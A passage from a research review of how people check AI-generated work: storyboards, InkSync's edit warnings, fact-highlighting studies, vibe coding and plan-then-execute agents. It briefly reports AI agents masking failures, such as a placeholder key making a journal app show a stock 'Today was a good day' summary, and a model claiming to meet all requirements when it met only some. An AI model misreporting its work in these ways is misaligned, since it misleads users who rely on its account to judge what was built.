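| Data Playwright | Script containing commands | No | Satisfaction, ease and commands changed |
| Text-animation editor | Clarifying menus and proposed actions | Not separately | Usability and interview comments |
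| Dreamcrafter | Stand-in pictures | No | Perceived success, certainty and methods used |
| HandMade | Four-view pictures | Not with users | Ratings, revisions, time and closeness to a chair |
| VRCopilot | Wireframes | Yes | Perceived control, creativity and effort |

None of these studies measured the share of errors that users caught. The researchers planted no errors, so they didn't know how many there were to find. Most of the studies also didn't test a version of the tool without the intermediate step. They therefore couldn't show that the step helped users catch errors, since people can often also see a misplaced chair or a missing animation in the finished work.

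The results show that people can use storyboards, scripts and draft images, and mostly like them. However, high ratings for control are not evidence of accurate checking. A LAVE user has good reason to feel in control, because they can approve every action and have the final say on every edit. But if the captions omit what makes a clip interesting, a search may miss the clip, and the plan will look no different. Someone who asks for a room to be generated automatically may feel little control and still notice at once that the bed blocks the door.

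Drafts may make the work more pleasant or reduce the number of repairs without making the final result more accurate, as with the editable spreadsheet plans and 3D previews in earlier experiments.

Researchers could test a tool like LAVE directly by giving all participants the same footage and a required order of events. They would secretly swap two clips in some of the edits, show the storyboard to only half the participants, and count both the swaps left in the finished videos and the correct sequences that people changed by mistake.

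### Extra work, misleading drafts and early commitment

An intermediate step gives the user something else to read or approve. One Data Playwright participant warned that too many commands could make the story in the script hard to follow. Another suggested adding a visual outline between the script and the video, which might make the structure clearer but would also be one more thing to check. The text-animation editor has a setting that approves every action automatically. This saves effort, but the user can no longer stop a bad edit before it happens.

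How much checking is worthwhile depends on the project. *OrchestrXR* (Liao, Ramani and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for researchers who build virtual-reality experiments. Its users review separate specifications for the study, the scene and the interactions. This much review may be reasonable when a small change could spoil an experiment, but excessive for a holiday video. But the extra step doesn't always feel like more work, as VRCopilot's similar effort ratings show.

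A draft can also differ from the final output. Dreamcrafter's flat pictures did not show how much space an object would take up, so a user could approve a good picture of a table and then find the table too large for the room. Vachha and colleagues later added rough 3D shapes that users can place and scale, but the study's seven participants had used only the flat pictures.

In HandMade's pilot study, one of the ten participants was satisfied with the pictures but not with the finished object. The model that builds the object can smooth away thin parts, join neighbouring ones or lose holes. Someone who checks only the pictures will miss any errors it introduces.

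*ReRoom* (2026) points out that tools such as VRCopilot work in virtual or reconstructed scenes, which makes it harder to judge a layout against the user's actual room.

Drafts can also make people settle on an idea too soon. One VRCopilot participant said of a room the AI had arranged, "it's like the bed's here, I might just keep it there". Another did not want to move much because the room already looked good. Some LAVE users worried that its suggestions could make them overlook clips they would have considered on their own.

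These comments are about accepting the AI's proposals, so they don't show that every intermediate step narrows people's ideas. An outline that users draw themselves may narrow their ideas less than a finished-looking room. Offering several options may also help. In VRCopilot's manual mode, one participant noticed a bright green and yellow bed among three suggestions and chose the rest of the furniture to match.

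## Checking facts while writing with a language model

A false sentence can look just like a true one, so it can be harder to spot than a misplaced sofa in a draft picture. If a model suggests that a travel email recommend a zoo that closed years ago, the writer could read the whole suggestion without noticing the mistake. To catch it, they have to suspect that this particular sentence needs checking and then look outside the text.

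Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Chat*, describe InkSync, a text editor that tries to help with both steps.

### Small edits instead of a new draft

When someone asks a chatbot to improve an email, it usually returns a complete new version, and the writer has to compare the two drafts to see what changed. In a survey of 64 office workers by Laban and colleagues, most said they copied parts of the new version into their own draft by hand, but 17% said they used all of it.

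*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people answered a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip using a model whose answers contained planted, plausible misinformation. The experiment measured how much of the misinformation reached their finished work. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), participants who relied on the model too much often pasted in whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task carefully. Pasting may be a sign of low effort rather than a cause of mistakes.

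InkSync makes wholesale copying less natural by having the model (GPT-4 in the studies) return a list of "executable edits". Each edit contains a passage copied exactly from the document, a replacement, and a flag that is 1 if the replacement adds information and 0 if it only corrects or rewords. For example, correcting "Lets plan a trip too Paris" gets a 0, and adding the name of a restaurant gets a 1. If the editor can't find the passage, it discards the edit. Otherwise it underlines the passage and marks the words to be removed and added.

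The text changes only when the writer accepts an edit, so the list of edits works as an intermediate representation, like the spreadsheet plans and storyboards in earlier studies. It is also just as easy to approve without checking, because the chat panel has a button that accepts every edit at once.

Writers using InkSync can request edits by chatting about the whole document, commenting on a selected passage or asking for several rewordings of it. The tool also has "markers", which run in the background and each suggest one kind of correction, such as fixing typos or making informal phrases more professional.

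### Warn, verify, audit

The model flags each edit that adds information not already in the document, and the menu for accepting a flagged edit warns that the edit contains new, unverified information. The idea is that a model can detect whether a statement was already in the document even when it may not be able to determine whether the statement is true. Laban and colleagues labelled 200 edits by hand without seeing the model's flags, and their labels agreed with the flags 97.5% of the time.

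The same menu has a "verify" button. If the writer clicks it, the model suggests search queries that open in Google. The writer reads the results, can mark the edit as verified, incorrect or uncertain, and then accepts or dismisses it. Because the writer judges the evidence, this form of co-audit doesn't rely on the model to check its own output.

Once the writer accepts an edit, it blends into the surrounding text. InkSync records which passages came from the model and highlights them in a separate audit view, in yellow if they added information and in grey if they didn't. A second person can then verify the yellow passages in the same way. This is useful even if the auditor is the original writer, who may no longer remember which facts came from the model.

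The warning marks only new content, whether it is true or false. An edit that removes an important qualification adds nothing, so it would probably get no warning. Neither the warnings nor the audit covers mistakes that the writer typed in.

### Emails with and without InkSync

In the first study, 52 people adapted emails from a fictional travel agency. They had five minutes to make each email more formal and add suggestions that suited the recipient and destination. Each person used three of six versions of the editor, none of which had the warnings, verification or audit.

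| Version | Typos and informal phrases left | Tailored suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary chat | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Chat with executable edits | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Comments and rewordings | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| Markers | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| All four editing tools | 5.2 | 4.9 |

With executable edits alone, people changed the text faster than with ordinary chat, but the differences in remaining mistakes and tailored suggestions weren't significant. The markers helped most with cleaning up the writing, and the conversational tools helped most with adding content.

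At least one major factual error appeared in 14.8% of the emails written with a conversational tool, compared with 6% of the others. Laban and colleagues take this as evidence that the conversational tools made such errors more likely. That's true per email, but those emails also contained more tailored suggestions (about 5 on average, compared with 2.2), so the risk per suggestion was about the same and the tools mainly gave people more facts to check. The real error rates may be higher, because the researchers relied partly on automated detection.

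The second study tested the warnings, verification and audit with 35 people. The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected to be less familiar to Americans. To ensure there were errors to catch, the system alternated between its normal instructions and instructions to include subtle factual mistakes. Participants edited one email without support and another with warnings and verification, then audited an email that someone had edited in one of those tasks.

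| Average per email | Without support | With warnings and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Verifications started | 0 | 2.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of inaccurate edits kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

With a warning and a search button beside each new fact, people accepted 56.5% of the false ones, down from 76.6%. This drop of about a quarter was statistically significant. The paper's introduction describes it as a 44% reduction in accepted errors, but 44% is the share of errors that people with the warning and button kept out.

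When people edited an email with verification and someone then audited it, editing and auditing together prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. This implies that auditors caught about half of the remaining errors, but the estimate is rough because the researchers chose only emails with at least five accepted edits for auditing.

A verification took 44 seconds on average, and 80% took less than a minute. People opened about 1.7 of the 2.6 searches the system typically suggested. The average time probably overstates the effort, since more than 500 verifications at 44 seconds each would have filled nearly all the time 35 people had for the last two tasks. The clock ran from the click on "verify" until the person chose a label, so it may have kept running while they did something else.

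The paper doesn't report how many accurate edits people rejected (false alarms). Everyone also seems to have done the two editing tasks in the same order, so people may have been more suspicious by the second one. Participants always got the warnings and the search button together, so the study can't show which of them helped.

Half of the suggestions were inaccurate, far more than a writer would expect from a current model. People who keep finding mistakes have a good reason to continue checking. It's less clear how long they would keep clicking "verify" if nine out of ten searches confirmed what the model had written.

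### Colouring phrases by how factual they seem

Even a 44-second check is slow if a text contains dozens of facts. A lighter approach is to estimate how factual each part is and show the estimate as a colour, so the writer knows which parts to check.

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 208 IBM employees. Each participant saw a question, an answer and a source text they were told to treat as accurate. In the first experiment, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in and with whom, and about half of the answer was wrong. Participants rated the plain answer and then six marked-up versions of it. Each version marked either whole phrases or single terms, by colouring everything on a scale from red to green, colouring only the doubtful parts, or adding numerical scores.

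Participants liked best the version that coloured every phrase. It raised average trust in the system from 2.63 to 3.31 out of 7 in the first experiment, and from 2.75 to 3.67 in the second, which used a medical question and one about human resources. Participants in the first experiment also found the answer easier to check with the colours (4.74 compared with 4.29). In the second, this increase was smaller and not significant (5.03 compared with 4.81).

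Colouring single terms made checking feel easier in the first experiment, where the answer had 10 marked terms, but harder in the second, where the answers had 17 and 39.

A system that correctly marks its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that leaves them unmarked, so it need not be worrying that people trusted the system more when half of its answer was wrong. Do, Ostrand and colleagues also found that trust rose among people who had thought the plain answer was inaccurate and fell among the few who had thought it was accurate. They suggest that the colours helped people calibrate their trust. Some of this pattern could be regression to the mean, since people who start with an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, whatever they see.

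The experiments can't show whether people's judgements became more accurate. The researchers asked how accurate the answer was only once, before adding any colours.

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) asked 148 IBM employees to imagine they were journalists using AI to write biographies. Each participant read four AI-written biographies of little-known people, and different groups saw different versions. Before any changes, an average of 43% of the claims in the biographies were false. After reading each biography, participants judged whether a statement about its subject was correct, and they could check the subject's Wikipedia page.

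| Version | Statements judged correctly | Tasks in which people opened Wikipedia | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

People who saw the false parts highlighted judged fewer statements correctly than people who saw plain text, although the difference was not significant. This is surprising because the highlights came from human fact-checkers, so anyone who followed them should have been right nearly every time. Some people may have skipped Wikipedia because they had the highlights, and then not used the highlights carefully, but the difference in Wikipedia visits wasn't significant either.

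People did significantly better when the false parts were removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. Do and Geyer conclude that hiding doubtful content may be better than pointing it out. But neither approach was significantly better than plain text, and people who never saw a false claim had less to mislead them, so their higher scores don't mean that they checked more carefully. A real system would also remove some true claims by mistake. Readers could see where text had been removed, because dots in brackets marked each gap, but they had no sign that other text had been made vague.

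*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Among outputs with similar scores, people still couldn't tell which were wrong.

### Matching quotes to their sources

A colour is more useful if the writer can click on it and see the evidence. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an assistant for developing stories about climate change to 26 creative professionals, including documentary makers, journalists, game writers and story consultants. The assistant drew on 162 research documents and supported its suggestions with quotes meant to be word for word.

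Participants spent 20 minutes with each of two versions. Both had numbered citations that opened the source document. The second version also underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, and clicking a quote opened the source at the right place. It included a 3D map of the documents too, but only six people clicked on anything in it.

Ordinary software coloured each quote according to how closely it matched the source. An exact match scored 1. A close match with some words changed or missing scored between 0.4 and 1, and a match on a few isolated keywords scored less than 0.4. Quotes that scored at least 0.8 were green, and those below 0.4 were red.

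Trust was higher with the underlines (5.11 compared with 4.58 out of 7), and people moved the cursor over citations six times as often (an average of 21.35 times compared with 3.46). Xu and colleagues interpret this as a substantial increase in checking. However, 525 of the 555 hovers in the version with the underlines were on the underlines themselves, which the other version didn't have. Hovers on the numbered citations fell from about 90 to 30. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the page having more items to hover over.

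Opening a source is better evidence of checking. People opened a source 2.58 times on average with the underlines and 1.77 times without them, but the difference was not significant. They made more visits of under 30 seconds with the underlines, as one would expect if the links took them straight to the quote. Several said they would have checked more with more time.

The colours directed attention to the quotes that most needed checking. People hovered over each low-confidence underline 3.24 times on average, compared with 0.86 times for each high-confidence one. The researchers reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotes and found that 79 were faulty. The assistant had invented 37 of them, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six.

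They didn't review the other 1,256 quotes in the same way. A green line means only that similar words appear in the source, not that the source is right or up to date, or that the quote supports the suggestion. One participant thought some answers about hydrogen were "misleading and not factually correct". Another complained of outdated sources, and an exact quote from an outdated report would still be green.

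The study shows that the underlines attracted attention and raised trust, but not that the finished stories contained fewer errors. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether people caught the faulty quotes.

### A general warning

The simplest cue is a notice that the model can make mistakes. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested one with 419 people in early 2024, when such notices were still fairly new. Each person rated 18 answers written by GPT-3.5, of which six were genuine, six slightly false and six badly false. One genuine answer described something as white. The slightly false version called it pale violet, and the badly false version called it neon green and said that space agencies were keeping this secret.

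With every answer, about half of the participants saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The table shows average accuracy ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, and detection rates. The detection rate is the share of false answers that participants rated 1 or 2.

| Answer | Rating, no warning | Rating, warning | Detected, no warning | Detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
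| Slightly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Badly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48.4% | 57.4% |

The warning made people more sceptical of false answers but not of genuine ones. The effect was small, though. Even with the warning, people missed about two-thirds of the slightly false answers and, on average, rated them just above the middle of the scale. The warning didn't significantly change how often people chose to like or share answers.

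A warning notice probably has less effect on a busy writer than it had in the experiment. Participants had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which gave them a reason to think about accuracy even without a notice. Many people have also now seen such notices so often that they may no longer read them.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a study that tried to make people more sceptical of AI by warning them in advance. They trusted AI less as a source of information, but specific false claims influenced their reasoning as much as before.

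### How cues go wrong

A cue attached to text can be wrong. In *HILL* (2024), Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues describe a tool that asks ChatGPT to answer a question and then fact-check its own answer. The tool highlights possible errors and calculates a confidence score. Half of that score is ChatGPT's rating of its own accuracy, and another 30% depends on how many problems it found. Sources count for 10%, but the tool checks only that each web address works, not that the page supports the answer.

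Leiser and colleagues tested the tool on 128 questions. It flagged 24 of the 38 wrong answers (63%) but also 28 of the 90 correct ones (31%), partly because it flagged subjective statements as well as factual errors. More than half of the flagged answers were correct. The confidence score was even less useful, averaging 83.8 out of 100 for correct answers and 82.4 for wrong ones.

Readers may also assume that unmarked text has been checked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty in individual passages, warns about this. Some methods generate several answers to the same question and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. If the model repeats the same false claim in every answer, these methods leave it unmarked. In the HILL test, 14 of the 76 unflagged answers (18%) were wrong.

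Writers are less likely to misread InkSync's warnings in this way because it marks all new information, regardless of the model's confidence, but they also have many more warnings to deal with.

Even a fairly accurate cue can do harm if the writer stops checking for errors elsewhere. In a survey of 17 people, Leiser and colleagues found that participants were less critical of factual statements from their tool than of those from ChatGPT (3.76 compared with 5.12 out of 7), even though the tool uses ChatGPT to write its answers. One interviewee said a low confidence score would make them reassess an answer. Someone who does this may also leave high-scoring answers unchecked, and the tool gave right and wrong answers almost the same scores.

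Whether such a cue helps depends on how much the writer would have checked without it. Someone who carefully checked only the 52 flagged answers in the HILL test could find 24 of the 38 errors. Checking 52 of the 128 answers at random would find about 15, so the flags help a writer who only has time to check 52. A writer who would otherwise have checked all 128 would miss 14 errors by relying on the flags.

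## Building apps without reading the code

People who build an app by describing it to a model often can't read the code, so they have to judge the app by using it. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, named this way of working "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post. He accepted every change without reading it. When he got an error message, he pasted it in with no comment, and that usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad" for throwaway weekend projects.

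In vibe coding, the user describes a feature, the tool writes the code, and the user runs the app, looks at the result and asks for a change. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of research papers and informal sources, found this loop in 57% of the sources it used to study how people work. Users often put error messages or logs into the next prompt.

Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, analysed about eight and a half hours of video of experienced programmers who said they were vibe coding. These programmers skimmed the proposed code before accepting it, and edited it by hand when that was quicker than prompting. One accepted a large batch of changes within two seconds because a glance was enough to recognise what they wanted. Someone who can't read code can't skim or edit it this way, and has only the running app and the tool's messages to go by.

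### What running the app reveals and hides

In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app-building service Lovable each build four web apps: a speaker scheduler, a task board, a shop and an image gallery. The systems then revised each app three times. The researchers checked every version against expectations they had written in advance and found 23 failures, with at least one from every system and in every type of app.

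DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026) covers more apps in less detail. DAPLab, the Columbia University lab where Vir works, built more than 15 apps with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The table combines examples from both projects.

| Failure | What the user sees | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a card on the archive does nothing | The archive stays empty | Trying it once |
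| The scheduler doesn't save its data | A complete schedule | Reloading the page |
| A new feature removes an old rule | A working task board | Trying something the rule forbids |
| The shop applies a discount to the wrong amount | A plausible total | Working out several totals by hand |
| Ordinary users get private information | Nothing unusual | Testing what each type of user can reach |

A button that does nothing is easy to notice because the user expects a response. Lost data is harder to catch because the app may work until the user reloads it. The image galleries from all three systems saved favourites by their position on the page, so a saved favourite could refer to a different picture after a reload.

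A test can miss a wrong calculation. In DAPLab's example, a shop should take 10% off any order over $40, but the code takes 10% off each item over $40. Suppose the owner tests it with one $50 item. Both rules give $45, so the shop seems to work. With two $30 items, the customer should pay $54, but the app charges $60. To notice the error, the owner would have to try that kind of order and know the right total.

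Some code hides a failure. In a journal app, a button was supposed to produce an AI summary of the day's entry. The coding agent had used a placeholder instead of a real access key, so the request failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". A user whose day had been good might accept this as a real summary.

Some vibe-coding bugs are easy to see. DAPLab describes the bugs in general as silent, but one of its own examples is a calendar that shows the days in a single vertical line instead of a grid. Security holes fit DAPLab's description better. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) identifies eight recurring ways that vulnerabilities get into these apps. The researchers found them by examining the code, its comments and its change history, which vibe coders don't read.

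Records of real coding sessions can't show how many errors such as lost data go unnoticed. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 sessions but counts a breakdown only when the developer corrects the agent or objects, so it leaves out errors the developer doesn't notice.

### What people say about checking

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. A third were non-developers with no formal programming training, a third novices who had done tutorials, coursework or small projects, and a third had professional or academic programming experience.

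About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it. The most common answer among novices was "often" (also about 45%). Non-developers gave more varied answers and tended to check less frequently. They were the only group in which anyone said they never check.

Participants also rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows each group's median answer.

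| Statement | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is often fragile | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I test or review the code carefully | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I re-prompt instead of debugging by hand | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

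Only the answers to the last two statements differed significantly. Non-developers relied on re-prompting more than professionals did, and they gave up on debugging more than either of the other groups.

People at every level of experience know that AI-generated code can be faulty, but those with less experience are less able to do anything about it. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception–action gap". For example, a non-developer may suspect that a shop app is miscalculating a discount but be unable to find the faulty line or tell whether a proposed fix is sound.

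The evidence for a gap between non-developers and professionals is stronger for fixing mistakes than for noticing them. In the survey, non-developers reported checking code less often than professionals did, but they were as likely to agree that they test or review it carefully. Some of this may be because the groups understood "check" differently. A professional might mean reading the code, while a non-developer might mean clicking through the app, and the survey didn't distinguish between these meanings.

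It also measured awareness only in general terms. Someone who has often heard that AI-generated code is fragile can agree that it is without knowing that a login page might expose other people's data. Fawzy and colleagues acknowledge this and present the gap as a hypothesis because they relied on people's own accounts. The group differences were also small, explaining about 5% of the variation in answers about re-prompting and 7% in answers about giving up.

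In a further analysis, people who spent more time coding without AI checked AI-generated code more often and re-prompted less. Once the researchers accounted for this and for how much and how long people had been vibe coding, group membership no longer predicted either behaviour. Practice at coding without AI may therefore help people check what a model writes. But the groups were based on programming background, so the analysis can't fully separate the effect of group from that of coding experience. People who like checking code may also choose to write more of it themselves.

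### When the output looks finished

Conversation logs provide evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in January 2026, each involving several exchanges. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as an app, a piece of code or a document.

People gave more direction in conversations with an artifact. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were less likely to question what they got. They were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

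One explanation is that people stop asking questions when something looks finished. Anthropic offers two others. Facts may matter less in tasks that produce artifacts, such as designing a screen, than in tasks like legal analysis. People may also check the result in ways the log doesn't record, by running the code, trying the app or sending a draft to a colleague.

The last explanation is especially plausible for apps. Someone who wants to know whether a button works will click it before asking Claude to justify the code behind it. The analysis also combined apps with documents, though a report needs a different kind of check from an app. The figures show that people ask fewer critical questions in the chat when there is an artifact, but that doesn't mean they check the artifact less.

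### How students tested and repaired an app

For *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched 19 students spend an hour building a personal budget app, which let them see checks that a chat log would miss. The students used Replit, which shows the running app but hides the code by default. Nine were taking an introductory programming course and ten an advanced one.

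Of the 1,830 actions the researchers counted, 1,164 (64%) involved using the app. The students were clearly testing it, but nearly always with ordinary inputs. Only 26 actions tried something unusual, such as a negative expense or an empty field. Geng and colleagues suggest that many students never got that far because basic features kept breaking. If so, these students spent the hour on visible mistakes and skipped the tests most likely to reveal hidden ones.

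When something broke, students in both groups usually asked the AI to fix it. Debugging accounted for 61% of all prompts. The groups differed more in what they told the AI.

| | Introductory students (9) | Advanced students (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of prompts that were vague requests to fix something | 28.9% | 8.4% |
| Students who referred to specific code in a prompt | 1 | 7 |
| Students who studied the code or logs | 4 | 9 |
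| Students who edited the code or logs | 2 | 3 |
| Students who tried an unusual input | 4 | 6 |
| Students who restarted the project | 2 | 2 |

A typical vague prompt was "The buttons appear but they don't work at all", sometimes followed by a message that it was still not working. One advanced student instead showed the model where to look and what the right behaviour was, by quoting the error, naming the part of the page where it occurred and saying which month the app should use.

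Three of the four students who restarted had asked for too much at once and wanted to simplify the work. One decided to "break it down one task at a time". Restarting throws away work, but it can make the next error easier to locate because fewer things have changed.

The study didn't report how many errors remained in the finished apps, so it can't show that the advanced students' prompts worked better. Even the introductory students had some programming background. People with none might write vaguer prompts, although they could still describe a problem well by writing something like "I added a $20 expense and the total stayed at zero."

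### Thirty-one error messages in a row

*Building Software by Rolling the Dice* (Chou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who tried to fix a web app by sending 31 prompts in a row that contained nothing but error messages. The study covered seven live-streamed coding sessions and 13 videos in which people discussed vibe coding. The user was not a professional programmer and was building the app with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 31 prompts took about an hour of a session that lasted almost five hours, and the user never opened a file during the session.

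The streamer was frustrated by the repeated errors but said, "I assume the AI knows what it's doing". They didn't understand a term in the error message and envied senior developers, who would recognise it. This resembles the perception–action gap, since the streamer knew something was wrong but had no way to pursue it except by relying on the AI.

The case is extreme, with error messages in 43 of the streamer's 79 prompts (54%) and in no more than 30% of prompts in any other session. The streamer was also performing for an audience, and the tools are now more than a year old. The 31 prompts may still have been useful. Chou and colleagues describe people resending "the same or derived error messages", and a changed message can give the model new information about what its last fix did.

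The researchers use "rolling the dice" to mean resending a request without adding anything. It made up about 40% of the prompts in two sessions and typically less than 20% in the others. One of those two streamers was a professional programmer making a 3D game, who admitted not knowing enough about game engines to instruct the model. A third streamer, who was not a professional but had relevant experience, rolled the dice much less. Knowing something about the particular project may matter more than being a programmer.

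Repeating a request can work. *Repair as Representational Work* examines one builder's public log, in which nine messages in a row were about a list selection that kept disappearing. Only one of them added information, by describing exactly when the problem occurred. The model fixed the problem three messages later, right after a prompt that added nothing. The paper sensibly does not credit either prompt, because the description may have helped with a delay, or the model may have found the fault on a later attempt.

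### Is asking again still a poor repair?

Models have become much better at fixing faults that someone describes to them. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 resolved 91.51% of defects when the task explicitly described them. If a vibe coder can describe what is wrong, asking the model to fix it is now a good first step, and probably a better one than editing unfamiliar code.

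The same model was far worse at anticipating those defects. It foresaw at most 35.85% of them, even with prompts such as an instruction to consider edge cases and missing details. This is a problem for people who judge an app by running it, because the model is least reliable on errors nobody has noticed. The 91.51% may also be optimistic for end users, since a message that the app is "still not working" gives the model much less information than an explicit description of a defect.

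Asking the AI for another change can also break something that already worked. In *Vibe Coding for Visualization Implementation* (2026), novices making charts rarely edited the code and kept revising their prompts instead. The AI sometimes met the latest request by violating an earlier one. When a prompt contained several requirements, the AI often met only some of them but reported completing them all. A user who checks only the newest change could miss both problems.

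Giving the agent more detail doesn't always fix a failing conversation. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes one in which the agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation setting even though the user corrected it, and never tested its assumption about which setting was responsible. One session can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why a user may need another way to fix the problem.

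People can go back to a working version without reading code. Several people in Chou and colleagues' videos made small changes and saved versions as they went, so that they could undo a bad change. The students Geng and colleagues studied could also restore earlier versions, but did so only seven times in total. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) avoided pure vibe coding.

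Re-prompting is a reasonable way to fix a mistake when the user can add a symptom, the steps that caused it or the expected result, but a poor one when the user has nothing new to add and doesn't check what else has changed.

### Stating what the app should do

Restated commands help spreadsheet users by translating code into plain English. FlowCheck, the tool that Vir and colleagues built, starts from the app's screen instead. The user clicks on a button and on whatever it should change, and FlowCheck turns this into a rule. For a promotional code in a shop, the rule might be:

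P(update the total using the code | click "Apply") = 1

The 1 means clicking the button must always update the total, and a 0 would mean it must never do so. Ordinary software then traces every path through the code to check whether the rule holds. If the shop displays "Discount applied!" without changing the total, the check fails.

Vir and colleagues planted 30 errors in four apps, and FlowCheck caught all of them without a false alarm. They also tested three models on finding bugs in the same code. The best result was 26, from Claude Opus 4.7 when it was given a list of the app's features and a checklist of edge cases. The models were worst at finding errors that involved several parts of the code. One model identified that the app failed to save a favourite for a certain type of customer, but classified this as intentional.

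The comparison favours FlowCheck because every planted error broke a rule that the researchers had already written, while the models had to infer what the app was supposed to do. The evaluation also didn't test whether people without programming experience would think of the right rules. For example, someone who forgets that a schedule should still be there after a reload won't write a rule about it.

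Only 11 of the 23 failures in the researchers' earlier study were of a kind that FlowCheck can fully check. FlowCheck verifies where a value comes from but not the arithmetic, so a shop that used the right prices but applied the discount to the wrong items could still pass.

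## Reviewing an agent's plan before it acts

Vibe coders usually learn what the model has built by running it. An agent that writes out a plan first lets the user correct it before anything happens, as a storyboard does for a video and unlike reasoning shown only after an answer. Researchers have tested this with everyday tasks such as exchanging currency, scheduling meetings and cooking dinner. These tasks aren't creative, but many have clear right answers, so they can show whether people without technical training correct a plan or simply approve it.

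### An experiment with 248 people

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six tasks to complete with an agent that used GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as logging in to a bank or creating an alarm. The actions were simulated, so no real money moved.

Participants were in four groups of 60 to 64. One group could not control the plan or the actions. Another could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. A third had to use the agent's plan but could approve each action, ask for a different one or specify one themselves. The fourth could both edit the plan and control the actions. Everyone earned a 5p bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

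Three tasks came with a correct plan and three with a faulty one. The researchers rated the final plans from 1 to 5 and checked whether the actions gave the right result. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome. Trust in a plan counted as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

### A currency exchange with a missing sale

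In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps, logging in and making the exchanges, and the second step had a sub-step for each exchange.

The agent could take only one action per main step, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped, even though the plan looks complete and includes a line for confirming that the sale went through. To get both exchanges, the user had to split the second step in two.

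Nobody who had to use the original plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of people who could edit it. Among those who couldn't edit the plan, 89% of the fully automatic group and 80% of the group that approved actions said they trusted it.

The tutorial had explained that the agent could take only one action per step, but someone who compared the plan with the request would have found both exchanges in the plan. The task therefore tested people's memory of an unusual limit on the agent more than their ability to recognise a bad plan. He and colleagues point out that other agents can take several actions per step, and such an agent might have carried out this plan correctly.

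People were more sceptical once the agent had acted. Trust in the execution was 52% in the fully automatic group and 56% in the group that approved actions, although the sale was missing every time. People who noticed the missing sale at that stage could not add a step, and with real money the purchase would already have gone through.

### When involvement helped and when it did harm

The table shows how often each group got the right result.

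| Task | Original plan | Fully automatic | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
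| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

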